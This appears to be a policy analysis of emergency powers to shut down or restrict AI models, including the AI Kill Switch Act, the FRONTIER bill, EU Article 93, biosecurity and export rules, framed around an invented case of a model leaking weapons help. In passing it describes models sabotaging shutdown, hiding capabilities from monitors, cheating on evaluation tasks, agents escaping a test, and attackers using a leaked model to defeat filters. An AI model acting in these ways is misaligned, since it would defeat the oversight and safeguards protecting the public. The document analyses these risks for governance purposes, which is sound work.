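Banning dangerous uses in an open-weight model's licence does not guarantee that users will comply. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work despite an explicit ban in the licence. A website that hosts a model could remove it, which would make it harder for new users to find but would not affect existing copies. Hugging Face alone hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, so searching for every modified version would be slow and probably incomplete. A company that runs an open-weight model for customers on its own servers can still close accounts and add filters.

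An open-weight model can also make misuse of a hosted model harder to contain. In the social media scenario above, attackers use a leaked model to devise prompts that defeat another company's filters. That company restores service only after it obtains its own copy of the leaked model and trains its defences against it.

The decision to publish is the last containment decision the developer of an open-weight model makes, because published weights are hard to recover. Özcan and colleagues would allow publication only where there is credible evidence that the developer can mitigate the risks. Stolen weights are equally hard to recover, but fewer people have them if the thief keeps them private.

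### The AI Kill Switch Act

Most of the measures above are voluntary. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the government order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, the sponsor of H.R. 9477. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January.

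The bill covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. It applies only if the company offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement could exclude a company's newest and most capable model, because that model earned nothing the year before. A court might instead count revenue from all the company's large models. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days and could then clarify which revenue counts. A company that only publishes weights would probably not be covered, because it doesn't host the model.

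The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures, including throttling, disabling a capability, and moving dependent customers to a backup or an earlier version. The bill doesn't require drills, which is a serious omission because a company may discover during an emergency that its shutdown procedure doesn't work or that nobody on duty has authority to use it. The Secretary could recommend drills in the voluntary standards the bill calls for, but requiring them would be better.

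The government's power to give orders depends on a "covered incident", which must happen outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
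- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The invented case clearly fails the first three tests, because nobody has died and the user, not the model, evaded the monitoring. The fourth is harder to judge. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarises it as the model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend, which would largely fit a CBRN leak. The bill's definition concerns the model's goals, but one of its examples is a model behaving contrary to its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context". A developer that tells its model to refuse help with weapons could argue that the leak matches this example.

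A court would probably reject that reading. The model was doing what its user asked, and people don't usually call that a loss of control. If it counted, every successful attempt to get a model to break its rules in a high-stakes context could become a covered incident that the company must report within 15 days. But the wording leaves room for argument, and Congress should say whether it means to include misuse.

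The bill's supporters describe it more broadly than its text allows. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that the bill would deal with deployed models that have "insufficient guardrails". It also quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that the government could act on "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only in its provisions on what companies must be able to do. The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The developer in the invented case would therefore have to be able to suspend the user's accounts, but the government probably couldn't order it to.

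The bill might also fail to cover the breach that prompted it. As Broadband Breakfast points out, OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face inside a test, using a model the company had not released. The government could argue that the testing exclusion stops applying once an agent escapes, because the bill describes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws) as testing in a controlled environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

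An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing it. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the technical records of its operation), which would help investigators, and notify the model's users of the order as far as practicable. Notifying users makes sense for a shutdown, but if the order concerned one suspected weapons-maker, the notice would warn the suspect. The bill needs an exception for cases where the police want to keep an order secret.

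A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order would stay in force during reconsideration, and the bill sets no expiry date for it.

### The FRONTIER bill's emergency orders

The July text of the FRONTIER bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would give the Secretary of Commerce a separate power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the Secretary could act before the risk had fully arisen.

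This fits the invented case much better. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes the danger of mass casualties from weapons help that is not publicly available. If the help was serious enough and other users could still get it, the Secretary could probably act before anyone was hurt. The order could also be limited to certain users, purposes or means of access, or apply only while a particular safeguard was missing. For instance, the Secretary could bar the developer from giving unverified users help with advanced virology until it had repaired its classifier. Once the repair removed the risk, the Secretary would have to lift the order.

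The Secretary would have the power to prevent an attack but might never hear about the leak, because the same bill requires developers to report misuse only after it has caused harm. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor, which would refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours of finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the assessor would first have to learn of the leak, and smaller developers would not need an assessor.

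The bill provides for a provisional order followed by a final one. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. It would last at most 45 days. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both took all the time allowed, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. If the Secretary missed that deadline, the bill would bar another provisional order on the same facts. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding.

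Under the FRONTIER bill, no court could review whether the evidence justified a provisional order until there was a final one, although a company could still argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. A company could lose its main product for more than six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. The Kill Switch Act allows a company to go to court sooner but lets an order continue indefinitely. A better law would combine the FRONTIER bill's expiry dates with the Kill Switch Act's early access to a court.

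The FRONTIER order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, later models trained largely on the original model's outputs. This would stop a developer from renaming the model and releasing it again. The order would not bind someone who had already downloaded the weights and was working independently of the developer.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Commission already has a comparable power. Since August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has let it request that a provider of a general-purpose model reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk-reduction measures when its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the company, and can make any commitments the company offers binding.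 A company that ignores a request can face a fine.

Article 93 does not require that anyone has been hurt, and the EU's Code of Practice lists CBRN weapons among the systemic risks that developers must assess. If the developer in the invented case offered its model in Europe, the leak could justify an evaluation and then a request to repair the safeguard. This would probably take far longer than a few days, because the Commission would first have to learn of the leak and test the model. Article 93 is better suited to making a reluctant company fix a persistent weakness than to stopping a leak in progress. A recall request would also achieve little against copies of an open-weight model.

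An amendment proposed in 2026 to the United Kingdom's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would provide for an emergency shutdown. The bill covers the security of essential services and the digital systems behind them, including data centres, so a power based on it would work best against whoever runs the machines, much like the Australian law on critical infrastructure. It could be useful if a developer refused to cooperate or had lost control of its model. It would be poorly suited to the invented leak, because the developer's servers may be outside the country and shutting down a data centre to close one gap in a filter would interrupt many unrelated services.

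| Power | Status, December 2026 | What the government must find | The invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | That a covered incident has occurred | Probably not covered, though the wording is open to argument |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, with a revision under way | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Probably covered while others could still get the same help |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | For risk-reduction measures, a serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | Could be covered, but slowly |
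| Amendment to the UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Proposed | An emergency | Doubtful while nobody has been hurt |

### Mistakes, abuse and users who depend on the model

Officials may shut down the wrong model, or shut down the right one on weak evidence. A leak makes this more likely because the crucial judgement is about uplift, and specialists can disagree about that even when they have the full conversations. The FRONTIER bill would require written reasons for a final order, and a technical assessment if the Secretary had published suitable methods, but a provisional order could come before either. Starting with narrow measures protects against these mistakes better than adding paperwork does. A mistaken block on one branch of virology does much less damage than a mistaken shutdown, and officials can widen the block if their concern proves correct.

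Deliberate abuse is harder to prevent. An administration could threaten to shut down a company that had criticised it or refused it a contract. The Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control makes this easier than it should be. METR has found that advanced models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks, so an official who looked hard enough could probably find a model pursuing a goal its developer did not intend at almost any large company. The requirement that orders be proportionate would help in court, as would the Secretary's required report to Congress. But a company that needs its customers' confidence might give in before any judge saw the order.

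Lieu replies that the government already shuts models down without a proper procedure. In June 2026 it used an export control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. He complains that officials had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and writes that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." This is a good argument for a defined power only if that power replaces the improvised ones. The FRONTIER bill would do this by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act has no such clause, so an administration could use whichever law had the weakest limits.

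The two bills would also conflict if Congress passed both. The FRONTIER bill would make orders under any other law unenforceable if they were based on imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law expressly referred to the FRONTIER bill's emergency section. The Kill Switch Act doesn't refer to it. Congress could still combine the bills, since a new version of the FRONTIER bill is being prepared. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has called for a similar power, which would let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

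DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raises two doubts about whether a switch would work. The first is that models may become able to bypass it. This matters for a model acting on its own, but there is no evident reason to expect a model that has leaked information to a user to resist a shutdown. The second is that the government would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Companies that cooperate may lose revenue, because customers who lose one model can move to a competitor's. A legal order protects a company from the charge that it overreacted, but both bills direct orders at particular developers. If the same trick worked on several companies' models, the government would have to act against all of them at about the same time. Otherwise, the first to comply would lose customers while the danger continued elsewhere.

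A shutdown may do the most harm to people who had nothing to do with the incident. O'Brien and colleagues warn that suddenly withdrawing a model could cause deaths in some industries. They recommend that developers and safety-critical customers agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and write it into their contracts. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing rules, but the section on emergency orders does not repeat this requirement. It should, because a hospital that loses its software under an emergency order needs a replacement immediately.

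Customers also need to practice using their fallback. Staff who have relied on a model for two years may no longer be able to do the work quickly without it. Regular drills that include customers would reveal this problem, which an agreement in a contract won't, and would give officials a better idea of what a shutdown would disrupt before they order one. In some uses, such as decisions about launching nuclear weapons, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that relying on a fallback could be riskier than limiting the role of AI from the start.

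## How biosecurity, chemical and nuclear rules connect with a developer's duties

Once a model's answers have left the developer's servers, the authorities can only watch the materials, laboratories and people that a weapon would need. Governments already regulate many of these. Nearly all the rules apply to something physical or financial, such as a vial, a factory or a research grant. A CBRN information leak may involve none of these until the user starts buying or building, so most of the rules would require nothing of the developer in the invented case. But some contain reporting duties that legislators could copy, and the developer would need to reach the agencies that run them.

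| Rule | What it follows | Status, December 2026 | What it requires of the developer in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select Agent Regulations | Possession of listed pathogens and toxins | In force | Nothing |
| US policy on high-risk life sciences research | Federal research money | Issued July 2026, still being phased in | Nothing, unless it takes such money, and then only for its own research |
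| US DNA screening policy (NSTM-6) | DNA bought with federal research money | Issued November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Nothing |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Toxic chemicals and their purpose | In force | Nothing |
| US chemical-facility standards | Sites that hold dangerous chemicals | Lapsed in July 2023 | Nothing |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons information itself | In force | Nothing for biology; limits on sharing if the leak were nuclear |
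| 18 U.S.C. 175 and 842(p) | A person's knowledge or intent | In force | No report |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | Each country's laws | In force | Nothing directly |

### Missing pathogens

Under the US Select Agent Regulations, laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins must register and allow inspections without notice. If an agent goes missing, the laboratory must immediately tell the police and either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the agriculture department's animal and plant health service. *Notification of theft, loss, or release*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires this report even if the laboratory has since recovered the agent or identified the thief.

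A laboratory can make its first report by telephone. Under the version of the rule for agricultural agents, which FindLaw reproduces, the laboratory must give the agent's name, the estimated quantity, the time and place of the loss, and the police agencies it has contacted. It must then submit a form within seven days. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) says a laboratory should make both reports even if it is unsure whether anything was lost.

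A developer holds no pathogens, so a leak doesn't trigger these regulations. They cover some genetic material that could produce a listed virus or toxin, but not a description of that material in a chat log.

Most of the report would still make sense for a leak. The developer could replace the quantity with an estimate of how complete the help was, and the building and room with the product and the number of accounts. The rule about uncertainty is most worth copying. A rule like the one for select agents would have the developer telephone on day 44, say it wasn't sure, and send the details by day 51. Under the FRONTIER bill, it could spend days deciding whether information was already public before telling anyone.

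Laboratories can comply with such a strict rule because it covers a published list of agents and only a few hundred registered sites. A similar rule for a developer with millions of users would need an equally narrow list of subjects.

### Research that depends on federal money

Other US biosecurity rules apply only to people who take federal funds. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful. Researchers who broke the rules could lose federal life-sciences grants for five years, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). The order gave officials 120 days to write a permanent policy, but they took more than 14 months.

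The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 policy on risky research. It bars federal money for work that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or weakening a vaccine. A researcher whose funded project may fall under the ban must stop work at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review bodies. Work that the National Institutes of Health flagged in 2025 stays suspended until the funding agencies finish their own guidance (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

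The policy applies if a researcher plans to make a biological agent designed by software, but it doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. A company counts as a research institution, so a developer that accepted federal life-sciences money would have to assess its own biology projects, but not its customers' conversations, which aren't its research. The policy also doesn't cover the user in the invented case, who lives abroad and has no known American funding.

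The policy lists an "information hazard" among the harmful consequences that can make research too dangerous to fund, so the government already accepts that knowledge alone can do serious damage. But it has not given developers anyone to notify of a leak. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a planned interagency group on AI and biology, but that group's task is to monitor scientific advances, and the policy gives it no role in receiving incident reports.

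### Orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who wants to build or alter a virus may order custom DNA from a supplier. The supplier can check the customer's identity and compare the order with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Leading suppliers agreed on a common procedure in 2009, including guidelines for reporting suspicious orders to the authorities, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of research funding. Trump's executive order of May 2025 left that condition in doubt, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

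The White House issued its replacement, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone spending federal life-sciences money on synthetic DNA will have to use an approved supplier. The supplier must send every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, to a screening service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2024 rules had set this threshold at 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). NSTM-6 also covers benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory. Except for limited offline use, a machine sold under the policy must refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised.

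A DNA supplier in this system will have firmer duties than an AI developer has under US law.

| Duty | DNA supplier under NSTM-6 | OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Screen requests | Must use a service that NIST has verified | Runs its own classifier, to its own standard |
| Know the customer | Must verify who is buying | Verifies some users, by choice |
| Report | Must report flagged orders to federal authorities | No general duty to report users seeking weapons help |
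| Keep records | At least eight years | Often 30 days or less for business conversations |

Part of the difference is reasonable, because a computer can compare a DNA sequence with a list, while a conversation has to be read in context, and a developer handles far more conversations than a supplier handles orders. But these reasons don't justify letting the developer test its own filter. NIST plans to test the screening services with realistic attempts to get past them, and it could test biological classifiers in the same way.

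NSTM-6 doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and NIST's work depends on funding that Congress may not provide. Scientists welcomed the policy but listed further limits, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarises reporting from the journal Science. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks a determined buyer could get around the length threshold. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that synthesizers already in laboratories are exempt, and that biologists can alter DNA without ordering any.

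The health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers because universities need to know where they may buy, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. But Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which supplier might let an order through. A public list of careful suppliers makes it easier to guess which others are careless. This problem largely disappears if every supplier has to screen.

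Two bills in Congress would require this, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate bill in January 2026, and it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Neither bill seems likely to pass before this Congress ends, and NTI is already asking the next Congress to merge them.

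In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter asking legislators to make DNA companies screen orders and keep records. HEAL Security reproduces an introduction to the letter that calls screening "a rare point of consensus". That consensus is easier to reach because the new duties would fall on DNA companies. However, Legis1 reports that Anthropic also proposed that month that developers should test their models for catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency. The letter's reasoning also supports a duty to report leaks. If AI is eroding the knowledge barrier, as the signatories warn, then the companies that can see this happening should have to tell the DNA companies, which control the next barrier.

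Outside the United States, Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to screen too, because they want American customers. The hypothetical user could still look for a supplier that does not screen orders.

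### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It defines them mainly by purpose, so a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and has an amount that suits that use. Member states also promise never to help anyone, "in any way", to do what the treaty forbids. International inspectors visit declared chemical plants, but they have no authority to examine an AI company's logs.

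The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments, which then pass their own laws. The US law, 18 U.S.C. 229, makes it a crime to knowingly assist someone in making a chemical weapon. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's car, mailbox and door, and the Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault. If a chatbot helped one person poison another, local police might therefore handle the case, and they are unlikely to know what to ask an AI developer.

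The United States also used to regulate sites that hold dangerous chemicals. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, about 3,200 high-risk sites had to write security plans, check staff against a terrorism watch list and report serious security incidents. Congress let the programme expire in July 2023, and since then federal officials could only offer these sites voluntary help. The lapse makes a developer's warning less useful, because officials can ask sites that hold a chemical to take more care but can no longer use the programme to compel them.

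The European Union has a chemical rule that suits AI better than either of these. Shops and online marketplaces that sell certain ingredients for explosives must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours of judging it suspicious. The seller needs only reasonable grounds for suspicion, not proof of what the buyer intends. An AI developer can observe about as much about a user as a shopkeeper can about a customer, and it has a far better record of the conversation.

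### Nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 controls "Restricted Data", which it defines as all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, or about making the material for them, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it's restricted from the moment someone works it out, even if that person has never worked for the government.

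The government tested the idea in 1979, when it sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer said he had drawn on public sources and interviews, but the government argued that the facts he had put together were still secret. A judge temporarily blocked the article. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the law could apply to a private citizen in this way.

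If a model assembles a nuclear design from scattered public facts, the public-access test that protects a developer under the FRONTIER bill might not help, because the assembled version could be restricted even if each part was public. A criminal conviction for sharing Restricted Data requires that the person sharing it at least had reason to believe it would be used to injure the United States or benefit a foreign country. That would be hard to show if the developer didn't know about the leak, and easier if it found the leak and didn't fix it.

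The Atomic Energy Act doesn't impose a general duty on private companies to report what their models have disclosed. It does make handling the log risky, because an engineer who emails it to colleagues may be spreading Restricted Data. A developer that suspects its model has disclosed such data should preserve the original log, stop anyone from copying it, and ask the Department of Energy how to handle it.

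Extending nuclear secrecy rules to biology would be a mistake. The first nuclear secrets came from a closed government programme, whereas thousands of laboratories publish research on viruses and toxins because doctors need the results. A rule that made dangerous biological findings secret from the moment of discovery would restrict every scientist who made one. Requiring developers to report serious leaks would give the government most of the information it needs without restricting anyone's research.

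### What a prosecutor would have to prove

A developer might worry that the leak itself was a crime. 18 U.S.C. 175 makes it a crime to knowingly develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to knowingly help a foreign state or an organisation do so. It is a lesser offence to knowingly possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. The user in the invented case may have no agent. The law applies to conduct abroad only when an American commits the offence or is its victim.

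The law that comes closest to covering a leak is 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which Congress passed in 1999. It prohibits teaching someone to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, including biological and chemical ones, if the teacher intends the lesson to serve a federal crime of violence or knows that the particular student intends to commit one. Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* says the law applies only in narrow circumstances and doesn't seem to have been very effective.

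The developer's staff knew nothing about the user until day 44, and even then they didn't know what the user wanted. The case would be harder if the user had told the model about a plan to kill people. A prosecutor would probably still have to show that a person at the company knew what the user had said, and no court appears to have decided whether a model's processing of a message counts as the company's knowledge.

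Neither statute requires anyone to report. Federal law punishes people who know of a felony and hide it, but courts require an act of concealment, so staying silent isn't enough for a conviction. A company that deleted the logs to protect itself would be at greater risk of prosecution.

Security Council Resolution 1540 has obliged every country since 2004 to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state groups. Countries must also control related materials, including equipment and technology. The resolution gives companies no direct duties, but it calls on governments to find ways to work with industry and inform it of its obligations. This provision would be a sound basis for asking other countries to set up contact points for AI developers. At present, a developer that wants to warn the hypothetical user's government may not know which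 ministry to contact.

### Whom to call first

In the United States, the first call about a suspected CBRN leak should go to the FBI's weapons of mass destruction (WMD) staff. Each FBI field office has a WMD coordinator, and under long-standing federal guidance, DNA suppliers should report suspicious orders to one. The FBI can ask the developer to preserve records, apply for a warrant and contact police abroad. Health officials know much more about disease, but they can't do any of these things.

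| Situation | First call | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Biological leak, nobody known to be ill | FBI WMD staff | Health department specialists, to judge the help |
| Someone may be ill or exposed | Emergency services and the local health department | FBI and CDC, within the hour |
| Chemical leak | FBI WMD staff | Agencies that can warn the sites holding the chemical |
| Possible nuclear weapons information | FBI WMD staff | Department of Energy, before anyone copies the log |

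Health authorities come first in the second case because a doctor who knows which toxin to look for may save the patient. In the other cases, an early alert to hospitals could cause alarm without helping anyone, and many more people would learn about the investigation.

The developer has to be careful about what it says by phone. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it restricts disclosing the contents of messages. Federal law defines contents to include a message's "substance, purport, or meaning", so a detailed summary of the conversations could be a disclosure. The developer can safely say that a biological safeguard has failed, that it has frozen the records and that it needs a specialist. If the specialist's questions persuade it that people are in danger, it would have better grounds for using the Act's emergency exception. A reporting law should remove this uncertainty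 by allowing developers to give a short factual summary to a named federal office.

Some channels for sensitive discussion already exist. In August 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, announced a classifier that separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. Government experts could not share weapons secrets, so they gave the company a list of warning signs that its engineers were allowed to see. The same method would work after a leak. Specialists with clearance could read the conversations and tell the engineers what kind of question to block, without explaining why the answers were dangerous.

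NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements, so its staff know people at both companies. But a testing office is poorly suited to taking urgent calls at night. Developers should have a few employees with security clearances before an incident occurs. The government has to sponsor those clearances because a private company can't grant its own.

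Biotechnology companies are less well connected. National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* describes bills from September 2026 that would require the Department of Homeland Security to identify these companies and include them in the councils where it shares information with other industries. The bills aim to protect biotech companies and their data, but the same contacts could also be used to pass on a warning about a leak.

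### Warning DNA suppliers without spreading the leak

DNA suppliers may have the next chance to notice the user. Sending every supplier the user's name and a description of the project would expose both to hundreds of employees. NSTM-6 could support a better method once its parts are working:

1. The developer tells the FBI which agent the conversations concerned and what help the user received.
2. Government biologists work out which DNA sequences such a project would need.
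3. NIST adds any that are missing to the list of sequences of concern, as part of a routine update.
4. If an order matches, the screening service reports it to the FBI, as NSTM-6 already requires.
5. The FBI compares the customer with the developer's account data.

Suppliers would see only a longer list of sequences, the developer would see no DNA orders, and only the FBI would have information from both. The update should go to every verified screening service at the same time, so that the user can't find one that hasn't received it. It should also expire after a few months unless a specialist renews it, because each added sequence will delay some legitimate orders.

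Screening companies have already fixed a flaw like this quietly. In October 2025, a study in Science showed that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could evade screening software. The companies released fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. But they had months to prepare, and an alert after a leak might have to go out in days.

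Anyone who can compare successive versions of the screening list will learn which sequences the government has started to worry about. Releasing the change alongside others makes it harder to spot. Encryption helps more, and the free service SecureDNA already uses it to compare orders with its list without revealing either side's data to the other.

The method would add little if the user were working on a well-known pathogen, because its sequences are probably already on the list. It would help most with the novel toxins in two of Anthropic's cases, which may not be on any existing list. The suppliers' records could be useful in either case. If the FBI obtained them through a legal order, eight years of purchases might show that the user had bought DNA before the first conversation.

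### Would these duties harm ordinary biology?

Infectious disease experts told Infection Control Today (*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, 2026) that the July research policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks by stopping work that was already carefully controlled. Rules for AI developers could also hinder legitimate research. A virologist who fears that a question about transmission will reach the FBI may stop asking AI models about it, and a developer that fears a penalty may block all questions on the subject.

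The blogger Cremieux puts the objection more bluntly in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. He argues that a vivid story about a catastrophe is not evidence, and that Chinese models would make any restriction pointless within a year. Some leading scientists also doubt that chatbots add much. Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize for work on gene editing, said in a June 2026 interview summarised by Legis1 that chatbots were not yet coming up with new ideas in biology. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that chatbots could soon make existing knowledge much easier to obtain. Both claims can be true, because a terrorist can do great harm with existing knowledge.

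The definition of a leak partly addresses the point about Chinese models. If anyone can get the same help from a free model, that help is readily available elsewhere and there is nothing to report. A duty based on uplift would therefore cover less as the knowledge spread, but the FRONTIER bill's duty would not, because the bill doesn't count other foundation models as public sources. Congress may need to revisit that rule if capable open-weight models make certain information impossible to contain.

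The fear of being reported depends on what triggers a report. If Congress used the July policy's seven outcomes as the trigger, it would cover a great deal of normal virology, because scientists often study how viruses spread or escape immunity in order to stop them. The policy can define those outcomes broadly because a panel of experts reviews a written proposal before the government withholds money. A developer's reviewer has only the conversation, so the trigger for naming a user should remain the narrower test of capability combined with warning signs.

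Verified access would also reassure scientists. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes a specialist who wants large new public datasets for curing disease, with only the most easily misused ones reserved for legitimate scientists. If access to AI models were tiered in the same way, a vetted virologist would get better answers and fewer interruptions. Governments could pay for an independent body to vet students, small companies and others who don't belong to a recognised institution.

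Supporters of DNA screening face the same complaint and reply that good rules can help an industry. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a universal requirement would write into law what responsible companies already do and stop careless rivals from undercutting them. Monrad and colleagues' goals for 2030 include both better detection and cheap, easy access for legitimate customers. A law on AI leaks should likewise require a measure of how much it harms science. Developers could report how many biology questions they refused, how many vetted users complained and how many referrals the FBI's specialists dismissed. If most referrals turned out to be ordinary vaccine research, Congress would have a reason to narrow the duty.

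## How export controls apply, and the order against Anthropic in June 2026

The user in the invented case lives abroad, so every answer from the developer's model crossed a border. US export controls cover some kinds of information as well as goods, so a developer that discovers a leak may find that it has also broken export law. In June 2026 the US government used export law to take two of Anthropic's models offline within hours.

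### How the regulations work

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and publishes a list of controlled items. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

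As Tech Policy Press points out, the items covered by the EAR have long included software, source code and technical data that nobody has published. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. The control list includes many dangerous pathogens and toxins, so instructions for producing one can be controlled technology.

Information can also count as exported without leaving the country. If a company in Boston releases controlled technology to a German virologist on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Germany, known as a deemed export. Releasing technology includes explaining it aloud or in writing, or letting someone inspect an item in a way that reveals it. The rule doesn't cover releases to US citizens, permanent residents or refugees.

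The EAR does not cover published information, which includes journals, library books, open websites and anything else the public can read and pass on freely. It also exempts the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. Model weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download are generally outside the EAR too, so export controls are of little use against open-weight models, which are already the hardest to contain.

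### Could an answer be an unlicensed export?

The control list matters only if an answer contains technology for something on it. Five weeks of help with a listed pathogen would probably include some such technology, but a general account of how viruses spread would not. The novel toxins in two of Anthropic's cases may not be on the list. For an unlisted toxin, a developer would need a licence mainly if it knew the recipient would use the information in a weapon, and the developer in the invented case didn't know that.

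If every fact in an answer has already been published, the developer can argue that the answer is published information. That argument is weaker when the model has combined the facts into a plan for one user, as it is under the FRONTIER bill's exclusion for public information. The EAR don't address how to treat such a plan.

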